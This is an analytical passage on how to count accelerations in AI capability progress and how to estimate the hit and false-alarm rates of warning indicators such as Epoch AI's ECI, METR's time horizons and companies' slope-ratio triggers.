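The simplest rule is to count a jump whenever a new model beats the previous ECI record by some minimum. Epoch AI's data from September 2026 contain eight such jumps since the start of 2024 if the minimum is two points, three if it is three points, and two if it is five. The two largest came from o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 that December, each adding more than six points.

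These counts also change when Epoch AI revises its scores. In an earlier data set, Gemini 1.5 Pro had 132.3 points and a release date of May 2024, which made it a four-point jump. In the September 2026 data, the May version has 127.2 points, below the record at the time, and a September 2024 version has 132.7. If a jump must be at least three points, the earlier data contain four jumps in 2024 and 2025, and the later data contain two.

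### The 2024 acceleration

Counting changes in the rate of progress gives a shorter list. Epoch AI's earlier analysis covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record. It fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a break date, and of the 5,000 dates it tried, 8 April 2024 fit best. Progress averaged 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The same method applied to the task time horizon gave a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

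Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, as a commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out. Epoch AI therefore used two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, and both favoured the break, by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. These calculations assume that the records scatter independently around the lines. They also count the break date as one parameter, which is a light penalty for a search through 5,000 dates. Only six of the 17 records came before the break, and the first four came within about three months of one another.

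The 90% interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. This is puzzling at first, because the most popular explanation for the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models, which OpenAI first released on 12 September 2024, after the interval ends. These models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

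One explanation is that the method left out the one-off rise, c. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis instead fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, without requiring the lines to meet. The non-reasoning line rises by about 6 points a year and the reasoning line by about 14. When the first reasoning models came out, the gap between the lines was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the other in early February 2024. A method that forces the lines to meet will therefore tend to put the break months before the models that caused it, so the April break and the September rise could easily be the same event.

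Alternatively, the new training methods may have begun to matter earlier. A commenter on the same post notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software engineering, which led people to suspect that its developer, Anthropic, had already used reinforcement learning.

Estimates of how much time-horizon growth sped up also vary. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months and tentatively suggested, based on six data points, that progress had sped up in 2024. After METR updated its tests, the doubling time for recent models was about three and a half months, twice as fast as the original estimate. Epoch AI also found a speedup, but its estimate of 40% is much lower.

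A change in the rate may also be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that developers were quickly scaling up reinforcement learning from a low base and would soon run out of room. Progress would then return to its old rate, less than a year ahead of the old trend, and the acceleration would have been a slow one-off rise. The ECI has not followed this pattern so far. By June 2026 the record was almost 19 points above the extended non-reasoning line, a lead of nearly three years at the old rate.

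### Epoch AI's study of four metrics

The most thorough test of the 2024 acceleration is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. For the mathematics index, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

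σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric:

| Curve | Form | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant rate |
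| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | One-off rise and new rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break | New rate after the break |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | Depends on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Rate grows exponentially |
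| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at date t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit the past well but predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later models, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the next six months, a horizon Epoch AI chose in advance.

It also prepared the data in four ways. The first kept only the models that set records, and the second used the main numbered releases from three laboratories. The third repeated the best score each day until a new record, and the fourth drew a straight line between records and took a value for each day. Daily interpolation prevents a period with many releases from counting more than a quiet one, but it adds no evidence, because the two records at either end determine every value between them.

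The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration in every version of the data. The reasoning split, in which reasoning models had a one-off rise and then improved two to three times as fast, predicted best across these three metrics. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on individual metrics, so the study couldn't establish a precise rate of growth.

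WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't recently trained them to work that way. However, the data include only about a year from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real break.

The forecasts in this study overlap heavily. In the September 2026 data, for example, three new records fall in the six months after o3 (April 2025), namely o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The six months after o3-pro contain GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. A curve that predicts GPT-5 well therefore gets credit for it in both windows. The table gives the number of separate six-month windows between each metric's first forecast and the study's publication.

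| Metric | First forecast from | Whole six-month windows by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | January 2024 | 4 |
| ECI | June 2024 | 3 |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | 3 |
| WeirdML | January 2025 | 2 |

The first three rows add up to ten windows, but these cover much the same months and many of the same models. The evidence for acceleration comes from three or four separate windows, all affected by the same change in training.

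Epoch AI checked the ranking of the curves by leaving out one model at a time or, in the daily versions, a continuous tenth of the days. A curve joined the "best-performing" set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI cautions that this technique is approximate and not a formal statistical test. Leaving out o1, for example, still leaves o1-mini, o3 and every later reasoning model, so the check can't measure how much the result depends on the whole episode.

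Fitting a separate line to reasoning models also relies on hindsight. Nobody could have done so in June 2024, because OpenAI had not yet released any such models. The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show that a forecaster could have predicted the break.

### Faster progress after October 2025

The evidence for a second acceleration comes mainly from one company. METR spent 11 weeks examining confidential data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express quotes the main result, that since October 2025 scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

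According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Almost all of it comes after the ECI's April 2024 break, so the new acceleration would be in addition to the first. METR also judged, drawing on more than the index, that progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

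Before METR's report, the same gain could be read as a one-off rise. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says Anthropic's scores followed a straight line until Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026. But Anthropic's estimates that place a break in the trend at an earlier model, Opus 4.5, show growth rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. These scores include internal benchmarks and are not comparable with the public ECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd objected that Mythos was a single data point and that the gain might have come from an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

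METR's assessment answers much of this objection. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it had data on three newer models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a single step at Mythos, but the internal models could not. Including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

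Outsiders can't fully check this result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In a separate review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

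The public ECI shows no clear second break. Epoch AI describes the record as rising in a straight line from September 2024, and the latest record in its data is from June 2026. An analyst can still find an acceleration by choosing which models to compare. The record rose by 9.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 Pro and by 18.2 from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the first period instead runs from o1-mini to GPT-5, and the second starts at GPT-5, the rates are 14.8 and 14.9. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro came out two months apart and differ by only 0.3 points.

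### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, a different kind of measure, also changed in 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and zero would be perfect prediction.

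OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that loss on the company's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for recent models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025.

The earlier period was slow because, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, there was little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's models became much more capable in those years, but reasoning doesn't lower pretraining loss, so the 2024 acceleration is nearly invisible on this measure. This suggests that the fall in 2026 had a different cause.

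Part of the pattern may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI has only a small amount of unseen text to test on. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the later improvement look more sudden.

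### Discoveries outside the benchmarks

Benchmarks may also overstate changes in what AI can do in practice. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in the rate of real discoveries, with January 2026 as a possible date for a change. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that mistakes probably remained.

Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used security library, disclosed six in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. For the data-transfer tool cURL, the number rose from nine to 36 by late June. AI was credited with most of the extra reports in these two projects, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's, which were running at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate. METR suggested that some of the rise might reflect more spending on the search for vulnerabilities.

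METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated too, though the evidence was weaker then than it is now. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, while the earlier record for a whole year was four.

None of METR's seven series on algorithms and optimisation showed a clear acceleration. One, the exponent that measures how quickly computers can multiply large matrices, had fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010. It has since dropped from about 2.37 to exactly 2.25, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). A test for acceleration can therefore go out of date within three months.

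### One episode seen through several measures

The 2024 accelerations in the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index are best counted as one episode. The three metrics cover many of the same models, the ECI and the mathematics index draw on overlapping benchmarks, and the same change in training methods can explain all three accelerations. An indicator that gave a warning in August 2024 would therefore have made one correct prediction, even though three metrics accelerated afterwards.

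The 2026 discoveries are not clearly separate from the changes inside the laboratories either. OpenAI reports that its groundbreaking mathematical results began when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Anthropic donated up to $100 million in credits for people to search for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. These discoveries are evidence that the new models can do more, but counting them as separate jumps would count the same models twice.

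It is harder to decide whether Anthropic's acceleration and OpenAI's are one episode or two. They began within months of each other, and both companies were using AI heavily in their own research. But METR attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, while OpenAI attributes its own mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. One acceleration appears in benchmark scores and the other in pretraining loss. A common cause is plausible, but the published evidence doesn't establish one.

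A sceptic could argue that the measures agree because they share a flaw. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, which are also the easiest to train on. Naam adds that the length of task that AI completed inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Tests can also become too easy. Lee reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a wide interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

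OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a less pessimistic picture of the same company. From March to October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on the shorter ones. This is rapid progress on real work, but without comparable figures from before March, we can't tell whether progress had sped up.

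A shared flaw could account for much of the measured size of the accelerations. But it doesn't explain all the evidence well, because choosing benchmark tasks that are easy to mark can't increase the number of vulnerabilities in OpenSSL or resolve open problems in mathematics. Agreement between such different measures makes it more likely that an acceleration happened, but it doesn't increase the number of accelerations.

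### Episode counts under stated rules

The table applies several rules to the record from January 2024 to November 2026, with ECI scores up to August 2026.

| Rule | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| New ECI record by at least two points | 8 | Eight models from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro |
| New ECI record by at least three points | 3 | o1-mini, o1, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Every measure with an acceleration counts | 7 | ECI, time horizon, mathematics index, Anthropic's index, OpenAI's loss, vulnerabilities, mathematical results |
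| Change of rate in the public ECI only | 1 | 2024 |
| Accelerations up to nine months apart are merged | 2 | 2024, and late 2025 to 2026 |
| Accelerations up to 15 months apart are merged | 1 | Everything from 2024 onwards |
| Accelerations with a shared cause are merged | 2 or 3 | Reasoning models, Anthropic's acceleration, and OpenAI's if it is separate |

Merging by cause fits best because each episode is meant to be one independent test of an indicator. It gives two episodes, or three if OpenAI's pretraining gains had their own cause. Someone who accepts only public scores would count one. Counting the seven measures in the third row separately would make a perfect record look far more convincing than it is. By the exact method, the lower limit for the hit rate is 59% after catching seven of seven events, but 16% after catching two of two.

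The shared-cause rule needs judgement, so the analyst should apply it before looking at the alarms.

### Counting by laboratory, benchmark or skill

An analyst could try to get more events by counting each laboratory separately. Four laboratories released their first reasoning models within six months. The table compares each model's ECI score with that of its laboratory's best earlier model, using Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

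| Laboratory | First reasoning model | Best earlier score | New score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | 129.1 | 136.6 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025 | 135.2 | 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 134.3 | 141.8 | 7.5 |

Three of the four gains are very similar, and Google's next major model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, added another 8.4 points in March. This is good evidence that the method works at different laboratories, but weak evidence about whether an indicator can predict jumps, because anyone who foresaw that the method would work could have expected it to spread. If the correlation between laboratories were 0.8, the design effect would make the four events equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

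Laboratories are more informative when their results differ. The next table uses the best public score each had reached by three fixed dates.

| Laboratory | 1 March 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 1 September 2026 | Points a year, first period | Points a year, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 126.5 | 146.9 | 162.5 | 12.9 | 17.0 |
| OpenAI | 126.2 | 150.0 | 161.7 | 15.0 | 12.8 |
| Google | 116.9 | 145.8 | 157.1 | 18.2 | 12.3 |

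Only Anthropic sped up, which fits METR's finding and suggests that the second acceleration did not reach every laboratory's public models at once. The differences are uncertain because an error of three points in the last score would change the second rate by more than three points a year. Google's first rate is too high because its earliest score comes from a mid-sized model. The table also leaves out unreleased models, which were important to METR's result.

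Counting gains on each benchmark as a separate jump adds little independent evidence if benchmarks usually rise together. In July 2025, METR analysed nine benchmarks in areas including mathematics, science, robotics and self-driving, and found generally similar rates of improvement.

Skills are slightly more independent, because some accelerate without the others. Progress on WeirdML stayed on its old trend while programming and mathematics sped up. Vulnerability reports surged in 2026 while chess software kept improving at about its usual pace. Most warning indicators predict only that AI in general will improve faster, so for them a new skill counts as a new event only if it speeds up at a different time and for a different reason.

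## Hit and false-alarm rates of AI warning indicators

A leading indicator should switch on some time before a capability jump (its lead time), while a detector identifies a jump already under way, after a detection delay. Analysts need to decide which kind they have before they score it, because a rule that credits only alarms in the year before a jump would give even a perfect detector a hit rate of zero.

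Warnings and detections can be hard to tell apart. An alarm in July 2024 would have come three months after the best-fitting break in the ECI, in April 2024, and two months before the first reasoning model came out, in September 2024. If both dates belong to the same episode, as seems likely, the alarm counts as a detection or a warning depending on which date the analyst uses for the jump.

### A detector for a doubled rate of progress

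*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the ECI and tested whether it could detect a sudden acceleration. The method estimates a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark. It uses the same S-shaped curve as the mathematics index in the previous section, but fits it to whole benchmark scores instead of single questions. To detect an acceleration, it then fits two straight lines to the frontier models' capabilities over time and estimates the break date from the data. It reports an acceleration if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeds a threshold.

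Real accelerations are scarce, so Ho and colleagues used artificial data. A typical simulation has 30 benchmarks and 600 models released between 2020 and 2030. Capability rises in a straight line until the start of 2027 and faster after that, with random noise of about 0.05 units. For comparison, real frontier models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the fit leaves out scores near 0% or 100%. Ho and colleagues varied the size of the acceleration, the amount of noise and the share of models that sped up.

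With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the detector flagged a doubled rate within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

A short calculation gives almost the same figure. If models come out at a steady pace, a longer wait gives more models and a longer line to fit, so the standard error of the new slope is proportional to the noise divided by T^(3/2), where T is the time since the break. If the noise is eight times as large, T has to be 8^(2/3) = 4 times as long to keep the same standard error.

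By the same reasoning, a fourfold acceleration should take about half as long to detect as a doubling, because it adds three times as much speed. Yet the size of the acceleration made little difference in the simulations, possibly because noise set off many of the alarms.

On average, the detector reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated records that had none. This rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of observation. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the detector only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

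The paper reports how quickly the detector picks up an acceleration, but not its hit rate, the share of accelerations it detects. Appendix D explains how the simulations generate data and lists more settings, but doesn't give the hit rate either. The hit rate could be well below 100%. If the threshold is two, the true ratio is exactly two and estimates scatter evenly around the truth, any single estimate has only a 50% chance of crossing the threshold. Repeated checks raise the chance of detection, but they also raise the chance of a false alarm.

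A faster trend may also be easier to detect in the simulations than in real data. In the ECI data described earlier, only 17 models set a record in four years, so a period of two or three months usually contains about one new record. One data point isn't enough to tell a faster trend from a one-off rise.

On real data, the detector placed a break in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This was the clearest acceleration in the public record, but the detector narrowly missed it because the ratio of the two rates, 1.95, was below the threshold of two. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to 1.7.

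This near miss is weak evidence about the detector. The gap between 1.95 and 2 is tiny compared with the 90% interval for the ratio in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which was 1.3 to 3.1. A threshold of 1.9 would have produced a hit, but choosing it now would mean fitting it to a known event, and the false-alarm rate would probably rise above 38%. Ho and colleagues also used data from well after the break, so their result doesn't show what the detector would have reported in mid-2024.

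### What one alarm is worth

By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of an acceleration by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. If every acceleration triggered an alarm, the multiplier would be 1/0.38, or about 2.6. An alarm would then raise a 20% probability of acceleration (odds of 0.25) to about 40% (odds of 0.66).

The table starts from the same 20% and varies the error rates.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate per record | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
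|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 64% | 0% |
| 100% | 38% | 40% | 0% |
| 100% | 54% | 32% | 0% |
| 60% | 38% | 28% | 14% |

With a hit rate of 60%, the alarm hardly changes the forecast, and neither does its absence.

### Three alarms at once

Agreement between metrics can make an alarm much more convincing. Suppose each of three metrics detects every real event and has a 38% false-alarm rate. If their false alarms are independent, all three will sound together in only 0.38³ = 5.5% of cases where no event is coming. Three alarms would then multiply the odds of an event by 18 and raise its probability from 20% to 82%. If the three metrics are copies of one another, three alarms raise the probability only to 40%, the same as one alarm would.

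Real metrics fall between these extremes. In a simple model, the three metrics share a single result with probability r and are otherwise independent, so the false alarms of any two have a correlation of r. The chance that all three give false alarms is then 0.38r + 0.38³(1 − r).

| Correlation between false alarms | Chance of three false alarms | Probability of an acceleration after three alarms |
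|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 44% |
| 1 | 38% | 40% |

This correlation is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85. But both series rise over time, so they would fit each other closely even if their errors were unrelated. A better test is whether they depart from their trends at the same times. They probably often do, because both are based on tests of many of the same models.

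The absence of an alarm is evidence against an acceleration. In Epoch AI's April 2026 study, three of four metrics showed an acceleration and one did not. Suppose four independent metrics each had an 80% hit rate and a 38% false-alarm rate. Three alarms would raise the probability of an acceleration from 20% to 70%, and the absence of a fourth would lower it to 43%. This calculation treats all four metrics as tests of the same acceleration. If the fourth measures a skill that developers weren't improving, the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence.

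### Checking every month

Ho and colleagues call their detection method ad hoc and suggest that sequential testing, which deals with data that arrive over time, could make it more reliable. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated on independent data every month for a year, has a 46% chance of giving at least one false alarm. Monthly checks on an accumulating record overlap, so the actual figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

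One solution uses a likelihood ratio. Each month, the analyst calculates how probable the data so far would be if progress had sped up by a stated amount, and divides this by how probable they would be if it had not. If progress has not sped up, the ratio averages 1 over all possible histories, even if the analyst uses the data to decide when to stop. Suppose the analyst sounds the alarm when the ratio first reaches 20. If that happened in more than 5% of histories, those histories alone would push the average above 1, which is impossible. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitoring continues.

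This protection makes detection slower. Suppose the acceleration raises the average monthly gain by one standard deviation of the monthly noise, and the noise is normal and independent from month to month. The logarithm of the ratio then grows by an average of 0.5 a month, so it takes about six months to reach ln 20 (about 3.0). If the increase is half as large, it takes about two years.

Those figures hold only if the analyst knows when the acceleration would begin. An analyst who doesn't know can average the ratios for many possible starting months. For an average over 60 months to reach 20, the ratio for the true starting month may have to reach 60 × 20 = 1,200 by itself, which takes about 14 months for the larger acceleration.

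Another common method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), limits how often false alarms occur instead of the chance of ever having one. The analyst keeps a running total of how far each month's gain exceeds the old trend, after subtracting a small allowance. The total resets to zero whenever it would become negative, and the alarm sounds when it passes a limit. With an allowance of half a standard deviation and a limit of four, the method averages about 336 months between false alarms and takes 8.4 months to detect the larger acceleration. Raising the limit to five increases these figures to about 930 months and 10.4 months.

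Both methods need a good estimate of the old trend, which is hard to get from a few record-setting models. If the estimate is too low, ordinary progress looks like a small acceleration every month and eventually triggers a false alarm. Serial dependence in the noise has a similar effect.

Analysts can study false alarms using quiet months and as many simulations as they want, but they need real accelerations to learn how often a detector catches them.

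### A leading indicator for research topics

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested an indicator that should precede a surge in papers on a topic. Such a surge isn't the same as a jump in what AI can do. They counted topics in 80,814 papers from five large AI conferences between 2017 and 2025.

Their indicator flags a topic that meets four conditions:

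- It first reached three papers a year within the last three years.
- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two yearly intervals.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

A topic "exploded" if its best year in 2023–2025 had at least three times as many papers as 2022. Khanbayov and Kurban applied the indicator to the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022:

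| | Exploded | Did not explode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Of the 71 flagged topics, 19 exploded, a precision of 27%, which is twice the base rate of 13.5%. The hit rate was 63%, compared with an average of 32% if the 71 flags were placed at random. The false-alarm rate, the share of non-exploding topics that were flagged, was 27%, so a flag multiplied the odds of an explosion by about 2.4.

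If the 71 flagged topics were independent, the 95% interval for precision would run from about 17% to 37%, which is clearly above the base rate. But many AI topics rise together. Suppose the design effect is 3, as it would be for groups of five topics with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The 71 topics would then provide about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the interval would run from about 9% to 45%, which includes the base rate.

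Comparing flagged topics with unflagged ones is a more sensitive test. Their explosion rates, 27% and 7%, differ by 4.0 standard errors if topics are independent and by 2.3 if the design effect is 3. The difference is not significant at the 5% level if the design effect exceeds about 4. The indicator may have some skill, but nobody has measured the design effect.

Even a well-chosen design effect can't correct for having only one outcome window. All 223 topics shared the same three years, during which papers with a language-model keyword rose from fewer than 340 a year to 3,720. An indicator that favours new, fast-growing topics might do well in such a period but badly when growth is slower. Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that a single retrospective test can't show how the indicator will do in future.

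Whether a topic counts as exploding also depends on how fast the field grows. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic with a constant share of papers would have grown 2.3-fold. Its share needed to rise by only about a third to meet the definition. Federated learning, one of the false positives, reached 2.5 times its 2022 count while barely outgrowing the field.

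Overlapping keywords create more double counting. The paper's ranking of popular topics lists "large language model" and "large language models" separately, and does the same for "diffusion model" and "diffusion models". In the 2025 data, the indicator flags "agent", "agents", "llm agents" and "multi-agent system". If research on AI agents surges, one correct prediction could count as four hits.

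Knowledge of the test outcomes could also have influenced what the indicator measures. Khanbayov and Kurban fixed the thresholds with data from 2017 to 2021, but they chose the four conditions after examining five past surges. The five included large language models and diffusion models, which surged mainly in the test years, and 3D Gaussian splatting, a scene-representation method that emerged in 2024.

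The indicator flags 126 topics for 2026 to 2028 when applied to the 2025 counts. At 27% precision, about 34 of them should explode, though the wider interval runs from 11 to 56. Reasoning, one of the strongest candidates, rose from 47 papers in 2024 to 216 in 2025. This flag came after reasoning models had already made their capability jump in 2024, so an indicator can predict growth in conference papers and still lag behind progress in AI models.

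### Anthropic's slope ratio

AI companies have begun to use the rate of AI progress as a trigger for stronger safeguards, so they need a way to detect when progress speeds up. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets a threshold at double the rate expected without much help from AI, provided that automated research could plausibly account for much of the increase.

Anthropic published one such indicator, the slope ratio, in its April 2026 system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for Mythos Preview. The ratio divides the growth of the company's own capability index after a chosen model by its growth before that model. With the break at Opus 4.5, the ratio was 1.86, just below two. Moving the break one model later, to Opus 4.6, raised it to 4.3, because the index grew 15.7 points a year before that break and 67.4 after it.

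The higher figure depends on at most two models, released 61 days apart. Epoch AI gives a comparable public score, Gemini 3 Pro's, an interval of 151.5 to 158.4, which suggests a standard error of about two points. If both of Anthropic's scores had independent errors of that size, a slope measured over 61 days would have a standard error of about 17 points a year, which is more than the old rate of progress. Errors shared by both scores would cancel, so the true uncertainty may be smaller.

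The old rate is uncertain too. Nine days later, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 estimated the trend up to Opus 4.6 at 13.6 points a year, based on eight models. Replacing 15.7 with 13.6 raises the ratio from 4.3 to 5.0 with the later slope unchanged.

Opus 4.7 scored only one point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. But Opus 4.7 didn't set a record, so it had no effect on the ratio. A detector that uses only record-setting models excludes this kind of evidence that a jump may have been a one-off.

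Outsiders can't easily repeat the calculation. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used scores read off a plot, since Anthropic hadn't published them as numbers. METR's later estimate of 1.9 is more convincing because it used several unreleased models and a longer period.

Any ratio of slopes also assumes that one point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability meets this assumption. The choice of scale alone can create an acceleration. Ho and colleagues convert their capability score C into a time horizon with the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58). If capability rises by a steady 0.55 units a year, the time horizon grows 7.6-fold every year. A plot of the time horizon in hours keeps accelerating, even though its logarithm rises in a straight line.

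### A common trigger at five times the trend

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposed a single rule that could fit the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It compares a company's newest record-setting model with an earlier one released at least three months before. If C is a model's score and t its release date in years, the rate of progress is

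r = (C_new − C_old)/(t_new − t_old).

The rule triggers if r is at least five times the company's baseline rate.

Anterola and colleagues applied the rule to Mythos Preview. Their baseline of 16.4 points a year came from only two models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the score rose by 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year, which is 2.66 times the baseline. Measured from Opus 4.6, which is too recent to qualify, the ratio is 3.29. Both ratios are below the five needed to trigger the rule. Mythos Preview would have needed to gain 30 points over Opus 4.5 to reach it.

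Measurement error is unlikely to cause false alarms because the threshold is so high. If each score has a standard error of two points, the rate measured over three months has a standard error of about 11 points a year. The threshold is 65 points a year above the baseline, or almost six standard errors.

The drawback is a low hit rate for slower but longer accelerations. Anterola and colleagues justify the factor of five by pointing out that five times the normal rate for three months adds as much extra progress as double the rate for a year. Both put a company one year ahead of its old trend. But a company that doubled its rate and kept it there would never trigger the rule, because its ratio would stay at two. After three years, it would be three years ahead of its old trend.

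A rule that measured the total lead over a fixed trend would catch both cases. For example, it could trigger an alarm when a company is one year ahead. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview was 5.8/13.6 = 0.43 years ahead. The rule's results would depend on the choice of baseline, since the public ECI record was already nearly three years ahead of the older, non-reasoning trend by June 2026.

Anterola and colleagues describe their rule as backward-looking. It measures progress made before the new model could help with research, so progress may already be faster by the time the rule triggers. The three-month minimum adds to the delay. At five times the normal rate, a company would make 15 months of ordinary progress before the rule could trigger. Companies could also postpone the trigger by delaying a release, because outsiders often don't know when a model became available internally.

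### Indicators from inside the laboratories

A true leading indicator would have to measure something that changes before capabilities do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) judge that the most relevant one is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest, for example, that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

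Nobody knows the hit rate of an AI warning indicator. Sarma and colleagues found that the field lacks both resolved forecasts to check forecasters' calibration and continuous, real-time insight into what AI models can do. The lack of resolved forecasts is partly unavoidable for artificial general intelligence, which has not arrived. Accuracy on short-term questions about benchmarks may not carry over to forecasts about it.

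The second problem is easier to fix, but the companies hold the best data. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. In its original review of the same report, METR judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR recommended that Anthropic report other evidence that could give earlier warning.

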